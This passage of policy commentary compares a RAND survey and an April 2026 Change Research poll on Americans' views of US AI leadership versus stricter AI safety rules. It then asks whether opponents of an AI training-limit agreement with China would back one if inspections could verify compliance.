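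RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* draws on a nationally representative survey of 2,000 people. In an April 2026 poll in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, most voters preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. The two results are compatible, since people can think leadership is very important and still give some of it up when made to choose. Neither poll shows what respondents would say if China had to accept the same rules and inspectors could check compliance.

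The seventeen Democratic senators who publicly asked for a verifiable agreement would find it awkward to oppose a deal over Chinese cheating if the inspections worked. Opponents have rarely said which inspections, if any, would be enough for them. A journalist or committee chairman could ask Sacks whether he would support a limit on training if a joint trial showed that inspectors could verify it.
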